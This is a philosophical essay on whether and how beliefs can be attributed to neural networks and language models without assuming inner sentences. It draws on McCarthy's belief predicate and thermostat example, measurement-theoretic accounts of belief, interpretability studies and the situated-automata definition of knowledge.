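# Attributing beliefs to neural networks without assuming inner sentences

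## What it means to attribute a belief to a network

To attribute a belief to something is to say that it believes a claim, as in "she believes that it is raining". People attribute beliefs to each other, to infants, to dogs and now to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes such a statement true of a person. Language models sharpen the disagreement because an engineer can inspect every number inside one and still find nothing that looks like the sentence "it is raining".

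Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, contrasts two kinds of machine that could answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. An older, symbolic question-answering program answers by looking up the statement "Paris is the capital of France" in a database, where an engineer could also read it. A neural network, such as a language model, has no such database. Training leaves it with a very large set of numbers that do not correspond one-to-one with facts, so nobody can find the statement by reading them. Both machines give the same answer, but whether both believe that Paris is the capital of France depends on what belief requires.

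### How the network arrives at "Paris"

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome on. These outputs are the network's activations, and a list of them is a vector. Activations change with every input, whereas weights normally change only during training, when an algorithm gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors at some task. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that the task for a language model is next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives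 "Paris" a high probability. To produce a longer answer, the model adds one token and runs again on the extended text. Further training, on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions.

Next-token prediction is the goal that first shaped a language model's weights, and later training adds other goals. Knowing the goal does not tell us how the trained weights compute a prediction, so whether that computation involves anything like a belief remains open. Some people nevertheless conclude that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts tokens, an inference Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy".

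*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes how a network completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". The network turns each word into a vector, and certain directions in the vector space, called features, correspond to properties. One component copies the "Michael" feature into the vector for "Jordan", and another combines the two into a single "Michael Jordan" feature. The weights leading out of that feature then add the features "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". A further component carries these to the end of the text, where they help the network predict "basketball". In the simplest version of this account, a single weight between two features encodes the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

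This is an idealised picture, and some networks may hold facts differently. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that memorised random pairings of subjects with attributes. The learned vector for each subject contained the sum of its attributes' vectors, and a later component only selected the attribute that the prompt called for. When the researchers gave the subjects suitable new vectors for a new set of pairings, that component worked for the new pairings without retraining. So the fact about Paris might sit in weights that respond to "France" or in the learned vector for "France" itself, and an engineer would not find it written out in either place.

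### Propositions, attitudes and credences

The object of a belief is a proposition, something that can be true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). A propositional attitude is a stance toward a proposition, such as hoping, doubting or believing that it will rain. The distinction between these attitudes matters for machines too. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that believing an earthquake has happened is a very different state from having an earthquake as a goal.

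Philosophers have two standard accounts of what propositions are. On the first, a proposition is a structured object made of concepts, much as a sentence is made of words. On the second, it is a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The proposition that Paris is the capital of France is then the set of all worlds in which that is true. A well-known problem with the second account is that 1 + 1 = 2 and the cosine of 0 is 1 in every possible world, so the two claims are the same proposition, and anyone who believes the first thereby believes the second. Structured propositions avoid this problem, but they can obscure the fact that a sentence that picks out a proposition need not resemble anything inside the believer. Sets of worlds make this plain because they have no grammar for the sentence to match.

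Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. Most theorists hold that evidence typically produces beliefs, and that beliefs serve as fixed points in reasoning and guide action (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025, *Belief*). For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and on the usual account should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A person may have a high credence in something without believing it. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, yet flatly believe that their son is at school,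 even though their credence in that is lower.

Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that we cannot securely infer a language model's credence in a proposition from the probability it gives a token, because that probability concerns a piece of text. For example, a model asked for the capital of France might divide its probability among "Paris", "The" and "It", all of which can begin a correct answer, so the probability of "Paris" could be lower than the model's credence that Paris is the capital.

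### Lasting and momentary belief

Most of what people believe is not on their minds. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom occurs to him. He has a momentary belief when it does and a lasting one the rest of the time. Philosophers usually call these "occurrent" and "dispositional" beliefs, but "dispositional" is easy to confuse with dispositionalism, a theory of what belief is in general.

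Chalmers applies the distinction to networks, where momentary attitudes would be in the activations and lasting ones in the weights. His example of a lasting belief is that Paris is the capital of France, which he believes even when asleep. Beckmann suggests the same mapping and observes that most discussion of belief in language models has concerned activations during a particular run, whereas the link from Michael Jordan to basketball is in the weights even when no one has mentioned Jordan.

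Matching lasting beliefs to a network's weights and passing thoughts to its activations is appealing but only approximate. If a user writes that the key is in the chest, a model can rely on this for the rest of the conversation without any change to its weights. The information is in the text and in the activations that the network computes from it. If this counts as a belief, it lasts longer than a passing thought but only as long as the conversation.

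Cases like this also make it unclear what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list several candidates: the model itself, an instance of it (the model together with the text it is working on), or a persona that the model has adopted. They let models reason for a while, branched off separate continuations and compared the beliefs they could infer from each. These beliefs shifted meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one instance and not to the underlying model. This choice matters for a belief about the key in the chest, though hardly for one about the capital of France.

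### Description, truth and inner structure

"The model believes that Paris is the capital of France" raises three questions that people often treat as one. Which sentence should an observer use to describe the system? What makes that description true? And how do the system's inner parts work?

Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees, even if it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. That sentence is an observer's description in English. If it is true, that is presumably because of how the device responds to the temperature and controls the heating. The inside may be no more than a strip of metal that bends as it warms, and nothing in the strip corresponds to the word "now". John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, also separated the machine's state from the sentence used to describe its belief. His formula B(s, p) is true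 when a machine in state s counts as believing the sentence p.

Whether a model believes something and whether it contains a statement of that belief are separate questions. People who confuse them tend to make one of two mistakes. Some reason that the model answers "Paris" and so must contain the statement that Paris is the capital of France. Others reason that it contains no such statement and so cannot believe it. Both inferences depend on a theory of belief, which people usually leave unstated. Behaviour alone does not reveal inner structure. For example, Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour fits the rule that pointy ears mean a cat as well as it fits the rule that slitted pupils do.

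An observer can predict much of a capable model's behavior by attributing degrees of belief to it, without examining its internals. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, some asked for a decision, and some offered a bet. The researchers inferred one number between 0 and 1 from some of a model's responses to each case, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. For highly capable models, the predictions put the responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably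 improve the predictions.

That is good evidence that credences are a useful way to describe capable models in problems of this kind. Smolin and Wilder deliberately don't address whether being useful makes such a description true. Their method also doesn't distinguish between inner structures, since two networks with the same pattern of responses would get the same number even if they worked very differently.

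### Content and format

Describing inner structure requires a further distinction, which Martínez (2025) draws in *Mental Representation*, between a representation's content, vehicle and format. The content is what it represents, the vehicle is the state or process that carries this content, and the format is how the vehicle works as a representation, in particular which computations it makes possible. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, use the same three terms but object to defining formats by their likeness to familiar things such as words and maps. They propose a computational definition, which suits a network because vectors don't look like words or maps.

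A map is the easiest example of something that can be true or false without being made of sentences. If north is up and the map shows a river above a mountain, its content is that the river is north of the mountain. That may be false, yet the map contains no subject, verb or preposition. Moving the mountain on the map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk to the oasis, whereas someone who kept the same information as a list of sentences would have to work out which others to revise. Sentences are better at leaving things open. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" is easy to write but hard to draw, because a map-maker has to put the lakes somewhere.

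A sentence-like format has separable parts that combine by grammatical rules, and the system's processes respond to those parts and their arrangement. A vector does not obviously meet these conditions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) shows one sentence first as a tree of words and then as a list of decimals in which no word is visible. It also explains why adding word vectors is not enough. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], their sum, [2.6, 1.5], can stand for "dogs jump". But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector.

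They propose that networks pair each word with a role, such as subject or object, then add the pairs together. To test this, they replaced networks' own vectors with vectors computed from an explicit formula of this kind, and the networks' behaviour stayed largely the same. They found such structure in seven large language models and could also edit it. When they changed the role of "clever" in the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

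A vector may have sentence-like structure even if nobody can read a sentence off it. Finding out the format of a network's states takes experiments. McCoy and colleagues tested how networks handle structured inputs in arithmetic, logic, code and language, which is a rather different question from how a network represents the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A single network may also use more than one format. *Formats of representation in large language models*, by Mallory, argues that language models do. On this account, some content is in directions in the space of vectors, some is in distances between vectors that the network's attention components can compute, and some representations are only labels, whose relations to one another mean nothing. Mallory also distinguishes what a network's weights represent from what the activations passing through it represent. A network could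 therefore contain representations without containing sentences. For example, a map-like state or a vector with no grammar could have the content that Paris is the capital of France.

### What the main theories require

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state with that content and the right causal role, such as informing the system's reasoning and choices. The state may have any format. The language of thought hypothesis is the more specific claim that thinking operates on inner states in a sentence-like format. For Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, believing that Paris is the capital of France means having an inner sentence with that content in the right role.

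Dispositionalists hold that to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to be disposed to act and react as a believer of it would, for example by saying so when asked or showing surprise at evidence against it. Some count private feelings among the relevant reactions, while Eric Schwitzgebel's term "belief*" covers only behavioural dispositions and does not require consciousness. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs it has under the best interpretation of it. In Goldstein and Lederman's version, quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

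Eliminativists think that neither people nor machines have beliefs, and that scientists will drop the word "belief" as they dropped "phlogiston", the substance that early chemists thought burning things gave off. Eliminativists can still use the word in everyday speech, as astronomers still talk about the sun going down.

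## Using sentences to describe machine states that contain none

"The room is at 20 degrees" uses a number to pick out one of the possible conditions of the air in the room, but the room does not contain the number. Robert Matthews's *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* sketches how several philosophers, including Paul Churchland, Donald Davidson and Robert Stalnaker, began to argue in the late 1970s and early 1980s that belief attributions work in a similar way. If they are right, "the model believes that Paris is the capital of France" uses a proposition to pick out a state of the network, and the network need not contain that proposition.

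### The measurement analogy

When we describe someone's beliefs, we relate that person to an object, such as a proposition or a sentence. Davidson argues in *Knowing One's Own Mind* that the person need not know this object or have it in mind. In a companion essay, *What is Present to the Mind*, he illustrates the point with weight. The Koh-i-Noor diamond weighs 109 carats, about as much as 490 grains of wheat. We could report every fact about weight by comparing things with one another in this way, but that would be tedious. Instead, we assign things numbers, which are not parts of the things themselves, and use the relations between the numbers to keep track of the relations between the things.

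Propositions or sentences could keep track of beliefs even if the believer contains no sentences. Davidson can correctly report in English that Sebastian believes Naples is north of San Francisco, although Sebastian knows no English. W. V. Quine, who thought cats have beliefs, made the same point about a cat that believes food's on but doesn't know the sentence "food's on".

Supporters of the analogy disagree about the grammar of belief reports. Churchland treated the words after "believes" as something like an adverb, so that a report describes the believer without relating it to anything. Davidson objected that any sentence can follow "believes", and that nobody has shown how we could understand so many adverbs from the words inside them. Matthews (1994), in *The measure of mind*, also outlined an account on which belief is not a relation. The dispute matters little for neural networks,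 because on either view a report can be true of a system that contains no sentence.

### What has to match

Numbers can represent a physical system when they share its structure, as Sider explains in *measurement theory notes*. If we put two one-kilogram bags of sugar on a scale together, it reads two kilograms, so adding the numbers corresponds to combining the bags. Other facts about the numbers may correspond to nothing in the system. For example, Glauer (2015) notes in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations* that air at 28 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as air at 14 degrees. The same two temperatures are 82.4 and 57.2 in Fahrenheit, so the ratio between the numbers depends on the scale.

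Anyone who relies on the analogy therefore has to say which relations among propositions match which relations among a believer's states. On Matthews's proposal, as Glauer reports it, relations of inference and evidence among propositions match causal relations among states. Suppose we describe one state of a household robot as believing that the key is in the chest and another as believing that the chest is in the cellar. The two propositions imply that the key is in the cellar. If the match holds, a robot in both states will tend to enter the state we describe with this third proposition, and will go to the cellar when someone asks for the key. We can then predict its behavior by reasoning about propositions, much as a builder uses subtraction to predict whether a shelf will fit.

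The prediction doesn't show whether the robot's state has one part for "key" and another for "chest". Inferring those parts from the sentence's success would be like inferring from the Celsius scale that a 20°C day is twice as warm as a 10°C day. The state may have such parts, but we would need other evidence, such as the experiments in which McCoy and colleagues edited the grammatical roles in a network's vectors.

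Weights have no preferred unit, and a one-kilogram bag of sugar also weighs 2.2 pounds. *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions* (Crane, 1990) argues that choosing a language to report a belief is like choosing a unit. We can report the same belief of Alf's, that snow is white, with an English sentence or a French one. We can't vary the proposition in this way, because relating Alf to a proposition that is true in different circumstances attributes a different belief to him. Crane concludes that believing is less like having a weight than like being somebody's son, since each son has one particular father whatever units we use.

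Crane is right about this difference, but it does not put propositions inside believers. A believer can really be related to a proposition that is not part of him, just as a son is related to his father. The difference does limit which sentences we can use to describe a belief. Two observers can both be right if one describes the robot in English and the other in French, but if one says it believes the key is in the chest and the other says it believes the key is in the drawer, they disagree about the robot.

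Sentences that are true in all the same possible worlds, such as "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1", are harder to handle, because someone can apparently believe one and not the other. Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, considers the suggestion that the difference lies in which sentences the believer would accept. We could test that on a language model by asking whether it accepts each sentence. But on this view, anything that never communicates would have no beliefs, and Stalnaker asks us to imagine intelligent Martians who hatch after their only parent has died and never meet another of their kind, yet still observe, calculate and experiment.

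### Does the match need inner sentences?

If reasoning about propositions predicts what a system will do, something about the system must explain why. Crane makes a version of this point, arguing that propositions are abstract and cause nothing, so a philosopher who uses them to describe beliefs still has to identify the properties of the believer that do the causing. A supporter of inner sentences could go further and say that a system's states will follow the relations among sentences only if the system contains sentences.

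An example from Stalnaker blocks this further step. Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. He says so when asked, and when he wants to visit one of the two cities and travel as few miles as possible, he goes to Liverpool. Suppose he does all this by consulting a mental map. It would be absurd to tell him that he lacks the belief because his information is not in the form of an English sentence. Stalnaker adds that if belief reports made claims about how information is stored internally, they would be far more speculative than they seem, and people would have far less authority about what they believe.

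A map also explains why some of Angus's beliefs fit together. If Liverpool is closer to Edinburgh than London is, and Glasgow is closer still, then Glasgow is closer to Edinburgh than London is. A map drawn to scale gets this right without anyone applying a rule, because the distances on paper are ordered the same way as the real ones. So something inside Angus must explain why his beliefs fit together, but it need not be structured like the sentences that describe him.

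Glauer suspects that the match does not hold for inner states at all. In this view, we use propositions to measure patterns in observable behaviour, together with circumstances such as what someone has seen or heard, and researchers have to find out separately what produces those patterns. Glauer also warns that we learn little from a match alone. Many mappings between any two structures preserve some relation or other, and as far as anyone can tell, one could map the movements of the sun and stars onto propositions. A belief report is informative only when we say which mapping we are using.

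Smolin and Wilder faced the same difficulty when they inferred a degree of belief from a language model's responses. A single number can encode any behaviour if one can freely choose how to translate it into responses. They therefore required the number to equal the average probability that the model would report, which fixed the scale, and required a higher number to make the corresponding decision more likely. They then tested the translation on kinds of request they had not used to fit it. For example, they described one choice as acting above a probability of one third, as avoiding an error twice as bad as the opposite error, or as taking a bet at two-to-one odds. These are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. After fitting the translation on two of these descriptions, Smolin and Wilder could accurately predict a highly capable model's responses to the third, even in a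 subject area they had also left out.

When the choice was described as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before they would act. Smolin and Wilder note that this could reflect caution about risk. Even so, an observer using the same translation for every description would mispredict those models, so the test can fail, unlike an unrestricted mapping onto the stars.

### The belief predicate

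The measurement analogy explains how a sentence could describe a state that contains no sentence, but not how to choose the sentence. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, proposed a way to choose. He started from the practical problem that even someone with a complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state, and simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. Suppose an operating system shared by many users won't run one user's program. An engineer might guess that the system believes the user has run out of computer time, or that it believes the program needs an unavailable resource. The engineer can often test these guesses with little understanding of how the system works.

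The sentence p in McCarthy's formula B(s, p) belongs to a language L that we choose for our convenience. He says the machine need not represent sentences of L in any way. We could write in English and use French sentences to specify the machine's beliefs. He wrote as though sentences were the objects of belief, but said his account would work equally well with propositions, which he had come to prefer.

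B is a first-order predicate, so it applies to ordinary items such as states and sentences. If we know how a particular machine works, we can write a B for it by hand. A general definition would be harder. It would have to take the form B(W, M, s, p) and specify, for any machine M in any world W, whether M believes sentence p when it is in state s. McCarthy could not see how to write one and thought it impossible, though he did not prove this. He thought Davidson's arguments against defining mental states in physical terms supported his view. Part of the difficulty is that engineers can build the same information-processing system from relays or from transistors, and that whether one of its states is a belief that the room is cold depends on what its other states are and what they do.

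McCarthy's alternative was to judge a whole assignment of beliefs at once. He introduced a second-order predicate, one that applies to other predicates. β(W, M, B) is true when B is a good assignment of beliefs to machine M in world W. B is good if it agrees with our ideas about what M would believe, even if those beliefs are false. Davidson and David Lewis took a similar approach to people, asking how an interpreter could work out all of someone's attitudes together.

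McCarthy gave seven criteria for a good assignment:

1. The machine's beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs.
2. Its beliefs change in a reasonable way. New ones follow from old ones, or come from messages or observations, and the whole set does not change too fast.
3. Its beliefs are as consistent as possible, although we will sometimes have to attribute inconsistent beliefs to machines and people.
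4. If some beliefs express goals, such as "It would be good if the room were warmer", the machine tends to do what it believes will achieve them.
5. If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless we are also attributing a goal that involves lying.
6. Where it is useful, the assignment includes beliefs about the machine itself, for example that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
7. The assignment is economical. It uses few beliefs, and they change little, as long as it still accounts for the machine's behaviour and changes of state. An assignment that suits a whole family of machines is better than one that suits a single machine.

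These criteria can conflict. If a language model asserts something in one conversation and denies it in another, we can attribute both beliefs and lose consistency, or attribute only one and treat the other statement as a lie. We might also say the two conversations involve different instances with different beliefs. McCarthy gave no weights for settling such cases. He expected further thought to make the criteria somewhat more precise, but wanted them to stay rather vague so they would cover many kinds of system.

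### What all good assignments share

More than one assignment may be good, so McCarthy needed a rule for deciding which individual beliefs a machine has. A machine in state s believes p if B(s, p) is true for every reasonably good B. Suppose there are two such assignments for the household robot. Both include the belief that the door is locked, but the first adds that the key is in the chest and the second that it is in the drawer. Then the robot believes that the door is locked, and it has neither belief about the key.

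We should add to the rule that a machine believes something only if it has at least one good assignment. Otherwise, a machine with no good assignment would believe everything, because it would be trivially true that every good assignment includes p, whatever p is. McCarthy acknowledged that there might be no assignment that meets the criteria.

He combined this with a second idea, definition relative to an approximate theory, which holds that some concepts have a clear meaning only within a simplified theory of the world. Suppose one ski instructor says that a student would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, and another blames the way the student placed his weight. They watch a film and agree that the first was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing in which one can change the bend of the knees and leave everything else alone, so neither tries to work out what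 else in the world would have had to be different.

McCarthy also gives a version with numbers. In some theory, a quantity u depends on x, y and z. All three are 1, and u is 3. If x is 2 while y and z remain 1, the theory gives u = 5, so "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true within the theory. Outside the theory, changing x might also change y, and u might then have some other value.

We rely on such a theory when we say that a machine would have acted differently if it had believed something else. We imagine changing that one belief while keeping the machine's other beliefs and goals fixed. A theory that lists beliefs separately lets us do this, even if no physical change to the machine would alter exactly one of them. McCarthy defines a relation, corr(s, s′), which holds when state s′ in the simple theory corresponds to state s in the detailed one. The simple theory may also contain quantities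 that correspond to nothing in the detailed one. He warned that a useful concept such as deliberate action can seem to disappear if we try to define it by the complete state of the world. An engineer who inspects every weight in a network and finds no beliefs may be looking in the detailed theory for a concept that belongs to the simple one.

Engineers already describe a computer at several levels, such as circuits and programs. In a related proposal, Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, added a level directly above the program, at which we describe a system by what it knows and predict its actions by assuming that it is rational. A programmer can ignore the circuits entirely because the values of a program's variables determine its result, but McCarthy had noticed that beliefs and goals never determine behaviour so completely.

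### The thermostat

McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat that switches the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. Between those points it leaves the heating as it is. The simplest way to assign beliefs to the thermostat uses three sentences, along with the goal that the room should be OK.

| Temperature | Sentence the thermostat believes | Message to the furnace |
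|---|---|---|
| At least a degree too low | "The room is too cold" | Turn on |
| In between | "The room is OK" | None |
| At least a degree too high | "The room is too hot" | Turn off |

Attributing these beliefs to the thermostat does well on the criteria, because they come from observation, are consistent, and lead to actions that serve the goal. The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs, and it does not even believe that the heating is on.

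All three sentences begin with "The room is", but the thermostat's three states need not share a part that stands for the room. We could replace the sentences with the single words "cold", "OK" and "hot" and predict the same behaviour. McCarthy says that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", and that the internal structure of the sentence "is a part of our language, not its".

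If someone cut the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this helps a person trying to repair the system. He had reasoned this way at home when the upstairs rooms became too hot. He considered that the upstairs thermostat might wrongly believe it was cold there, or that the furnace thermostat might wrongly believe the water was too cold. Attributing beliefs gave him two sensible things to check, though neither thermostat was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the system could not stop the flow of hot water.

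### Rival assignments

McCarthy's rule works well only if the good assignments largely agree. If a machine had two equally good assignments with no sentence in common, the rule would attribute no beliefs to it, however well either assignment predicted its behaviour. McCarthy thought this unlikely for any system of practical interest and compared the problem to codebreaking. A codebreaker looks for a cipher and a plausible message that together would produce the coded text. He cannot prove that no other combination would work, but people almost never find two solutions unless the text is very short. Similarly, if an assignment of beliefs makes sense of a lot of behaviour, an equally good rival is improbable.

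By this comparison, a thermostat is a very short text. A rival assignment could give it the beliefs that its metal strip is too straight, too bent or just right. McCarthy can exclude this assignment because he prefers ones that suit a whole family of machines, and an electronic thermostat has no metal strip. He can also accommodate a more complex assignment that he mentions, on which the thermostat has one belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be. When the room is too cold, those two beliefs obviously imply "The room is too cold", so the assignment should include that sentence too.

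But the three sentences could instead be about the air next to the thermostat. This assignment also applies to every thermostat, uses only three sentences, and accounts for the same messages to the furnace. If a lamp warms the air around the thermostat while the rest of the room freezes, the thermostat's belief is false if it is about the room and true if it is about the nearby air. None of the seven criteria clearly favours either assignment. If both are reasonably good, the thermostat does not believe that the room is too cold, and McCarthy's own example fails his test.

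One response is to treat the two assignments as two scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. According to *Measuring the Mental*, Davidson used the measurement analogy this way to extend Quine's claim that a language can have more than one correct translation. This response works when the rival sentences express the same proposition in different words, but here they express different propositions, as the lamp example clearly shows. Crane points out that a different proposition means a different belief.

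More behaviour would help decide between the two. If a robot carried its thermometer around the room before turning on the heating, the belief about the room would explain its behaviour better. Language models behave in far more varied ways than thermostats, so an interpreter should expect fewer rival assignments. Some may remain, because behaviour that distinguishes two assignments in one subject may be missing in another.

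McCarthy also argued that if radically different assignments of beliefs were often equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in the beliefs of people we know. This argument is less convincing, because we interpret our acquaintances by habit and rarely construct a rival account of what they believe, so we could easily miss one. These habits also developed for interpreting people, and they may not lead us to a single assignment for a neural network.

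McCarthy's own account suggests a better check, using a program that stores sentences in its memory and decides what to do by drawing inferences from them. Under good criteria, those sentences ought to count as the program's beliefs. McCarthy admitted that he would be somewhat embarrassed if someone found an entirely different assignment of beliefs that scored as highly under the criteria. An engineer could run this check on a symbolic program but not on an ordinary neural network, which has no stored list of sentences to compare with the assigned beliefs.

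### Is this belief too cheap?

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher John Searle calls the claim that thermostats have beliefs his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for computers. Searle once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy named the three beliefs. Searle's passage is more mockery than argument, but it reflects a serious worry that if a thermostat has beliefs, saying that a language model has them may tell us very little about the model.

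McCarthy's reply depends partly on economy. If two assignments of beliefs account equally well for what a machine does, and one contains all the beliefs of the other plus some extra ones, we should prefer the smaller. A stone that never changes and does nothing leaves us nothing to account for, so we should attribute no beliefs to it. For the same reason, we should not attribute beliefs about Waterloo to the thermostat.

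This helps us keep a list of beliefs short, but it is less helpful in deciding whether to attribute beliefs at all. One could say that a stone rolling down a hill wants to reach the bottom and believes that the bottom is below it. We could object that physics already explains the stone, but McCarthy concedes that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without beliefs too. He calls attributing beliefs to a thermostat legitimate but of modest benefit, and says that he defends it partly to provoke people who think any talk of machine beliefs is sloppy. Economy therefore gives him a scale of usefulness, with thermostats near the bottom and systems that we understand poorly much higher up, rather than a sharp boundary between things with beliefs and things without them.

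McCarthy also claims little when he attributes a belief to a machine. He attributes each mental quality separately, so saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold does not imply that it understands anything or has feelings, and he refuses to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X". Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness will reject this approach at the outset, and nothing in the seven criteria could change that person's mind.

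McCarthy's approach can be strict about particular beliefs, however. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued for attributing mental qualities to chess programs, but McCarthy thought that Dennett attributed too much. McCarthy said that the programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost no general beliefs about chess, and that this lack explained many of their weaknesses. He also denied that a program believes a law of logic merely because it reasons according to it. To believe the law, the program would need a language that could express sentences about sentences.

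## Defining belief by what a network's state carries about the world

McCarthy attributed to a machine the beliefs that made the most sense of its behaviour. Beliefs about the room and beliefs about the air beside the thermostat explained the thermostat's behaviour equally well. In the 1980s, some researchers who designed robots and distributed computer systems instead defined knowledge by the connection between a machine's state and its surroundings. Their definition applies to anything that has states, including a neural network, and does not require inner sentences. Belief, unlike knowledge, can be false, so we have to loosen the definition to cover it.

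### Stored formulas and correlated states

*Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two accounts of machine knowledge. On the view then standard in artificial intelligence, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes that fact as a sentence of a formal language, or encodes other sentences from which a logical system can derive it. On the situated-automata approach, a machine's knowledge depends on how its state relates to the state of its environment over time. Engineers who take this approach still use logic, but as a "metalanguage" for describing the machine from outside, much as McCarthy used his language L.

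Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, applied the idea to digital machines, starting from single logic gates. They treated the parts of a machine as agents that pass information to one another. On their definition of knowledge, a machine can satisfy S5, a standard logic of knowledge, without storing any formulas.

They also built tools for designing such machines. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* (1994), an online overview of their work, quotes Kaelbling's description of a compiler called RULER. The programmer specifies that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer also specifies that an output bit, when on, should mean that the ground is wet. RULER then produces a circuit whose output has that meaning,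 though the circuit contains none of the programmer's sentences about rain and wet ground.

In *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, Kaelbling treats stored sentences as one design option among others, often inefficient and hard to keep correct but preferable in some cases. Nobody writes a specification like RULER's for a neural network, because training sets the weights. An observer therefore has to work in reverse, from the finished circuit to sentences that describe what its states carry about the world.

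### Truth in every state the component cannot tell apart

In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) state the definition precisely. A system has an environment and several components, each in some local state. A global state consists of the environment's state and the local states of all the components. A component knows p if p is true in every global state of the system in which that component has its current local state.

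Imagine a unit that receives signals from a heat sensor and a humidity sensor, and fires if either reads yes. Assume for the moment that the sensors never make mistakes. There are four kinds of weather, and the unit fires in three of them: hot and humid, hot and dry, and cool and humid. "The weather is hot or humid" is true in all three, so a firing unit knows that the weather is hot or humid. It does not know that the weather is hot, because it would also fire in cool, humid weather, or that the weather is humid, because it would also fire in hot, dry weather. A silent unit knows that the weather is cool and dry.

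The sentence "it is hot or humid" has two halves joined by "or", but the unit's state is just firing, which has no parts. The two incoming wires correspond to the two halves, but the unit's state does not preserve which wire was active. We could replace the sensors and wires with a single strip of material that bends in heat and in damp and closes a switch, and the closed switch would carry the same information as the firing unit.

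The definition yields the laws of S5 directly. Let C be the set of all global states in which the component's local state is the same as it is now. The component then knows p exactly when p is true in every state in C.

1. The component knows every truth of logic, because these are true in every global state.
2. If it knows p, and knows that p implies q, then it knows q. Wherever p and "p implies q" are both true, q is true too.
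3. Whatever it knows is true, because the actual global state is one of the states in C.
4. If it knows p, it knows that it knows p. The component has the same local state everywhere in C, so we would get the same set C if we started from any other state in it.
5. If it does not know p, it knows that it does not know p. Here p is false somewhere in C, and we again get the same C from every state in it.

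Philosophers have objected to S5 as an account of human knowledge because people miss many consequences of what they know and are often unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues reply that neither objection affects their notion of knowledge, which is "external". A designer uses it to reason about a system, and the component cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. When the unit fires, it "knows that it does not know that it is hot", but this means only that firing never guarantees heat, not that the unit reflects on its ignorance.

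Facts about a system can add laws to these five. Fagin and colleagues imagine two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe the weather in San Francisco and then exchange honest messages. Suppose Alice does not know whether it is raining, but knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it is, or it is dry and Bob does not know it is dry. S5 allows this. But if it were dry, Bob could say that he did not know it was raining, and Alice could deduce that it was dry. The robots would have discovered the weather just by talking, although neither had any information about it. This is impossible, so it must be raining. The same reasoning applies in every global state where Alice has this information, so she knows that it is raining, which contradicts the assumption that she does not.

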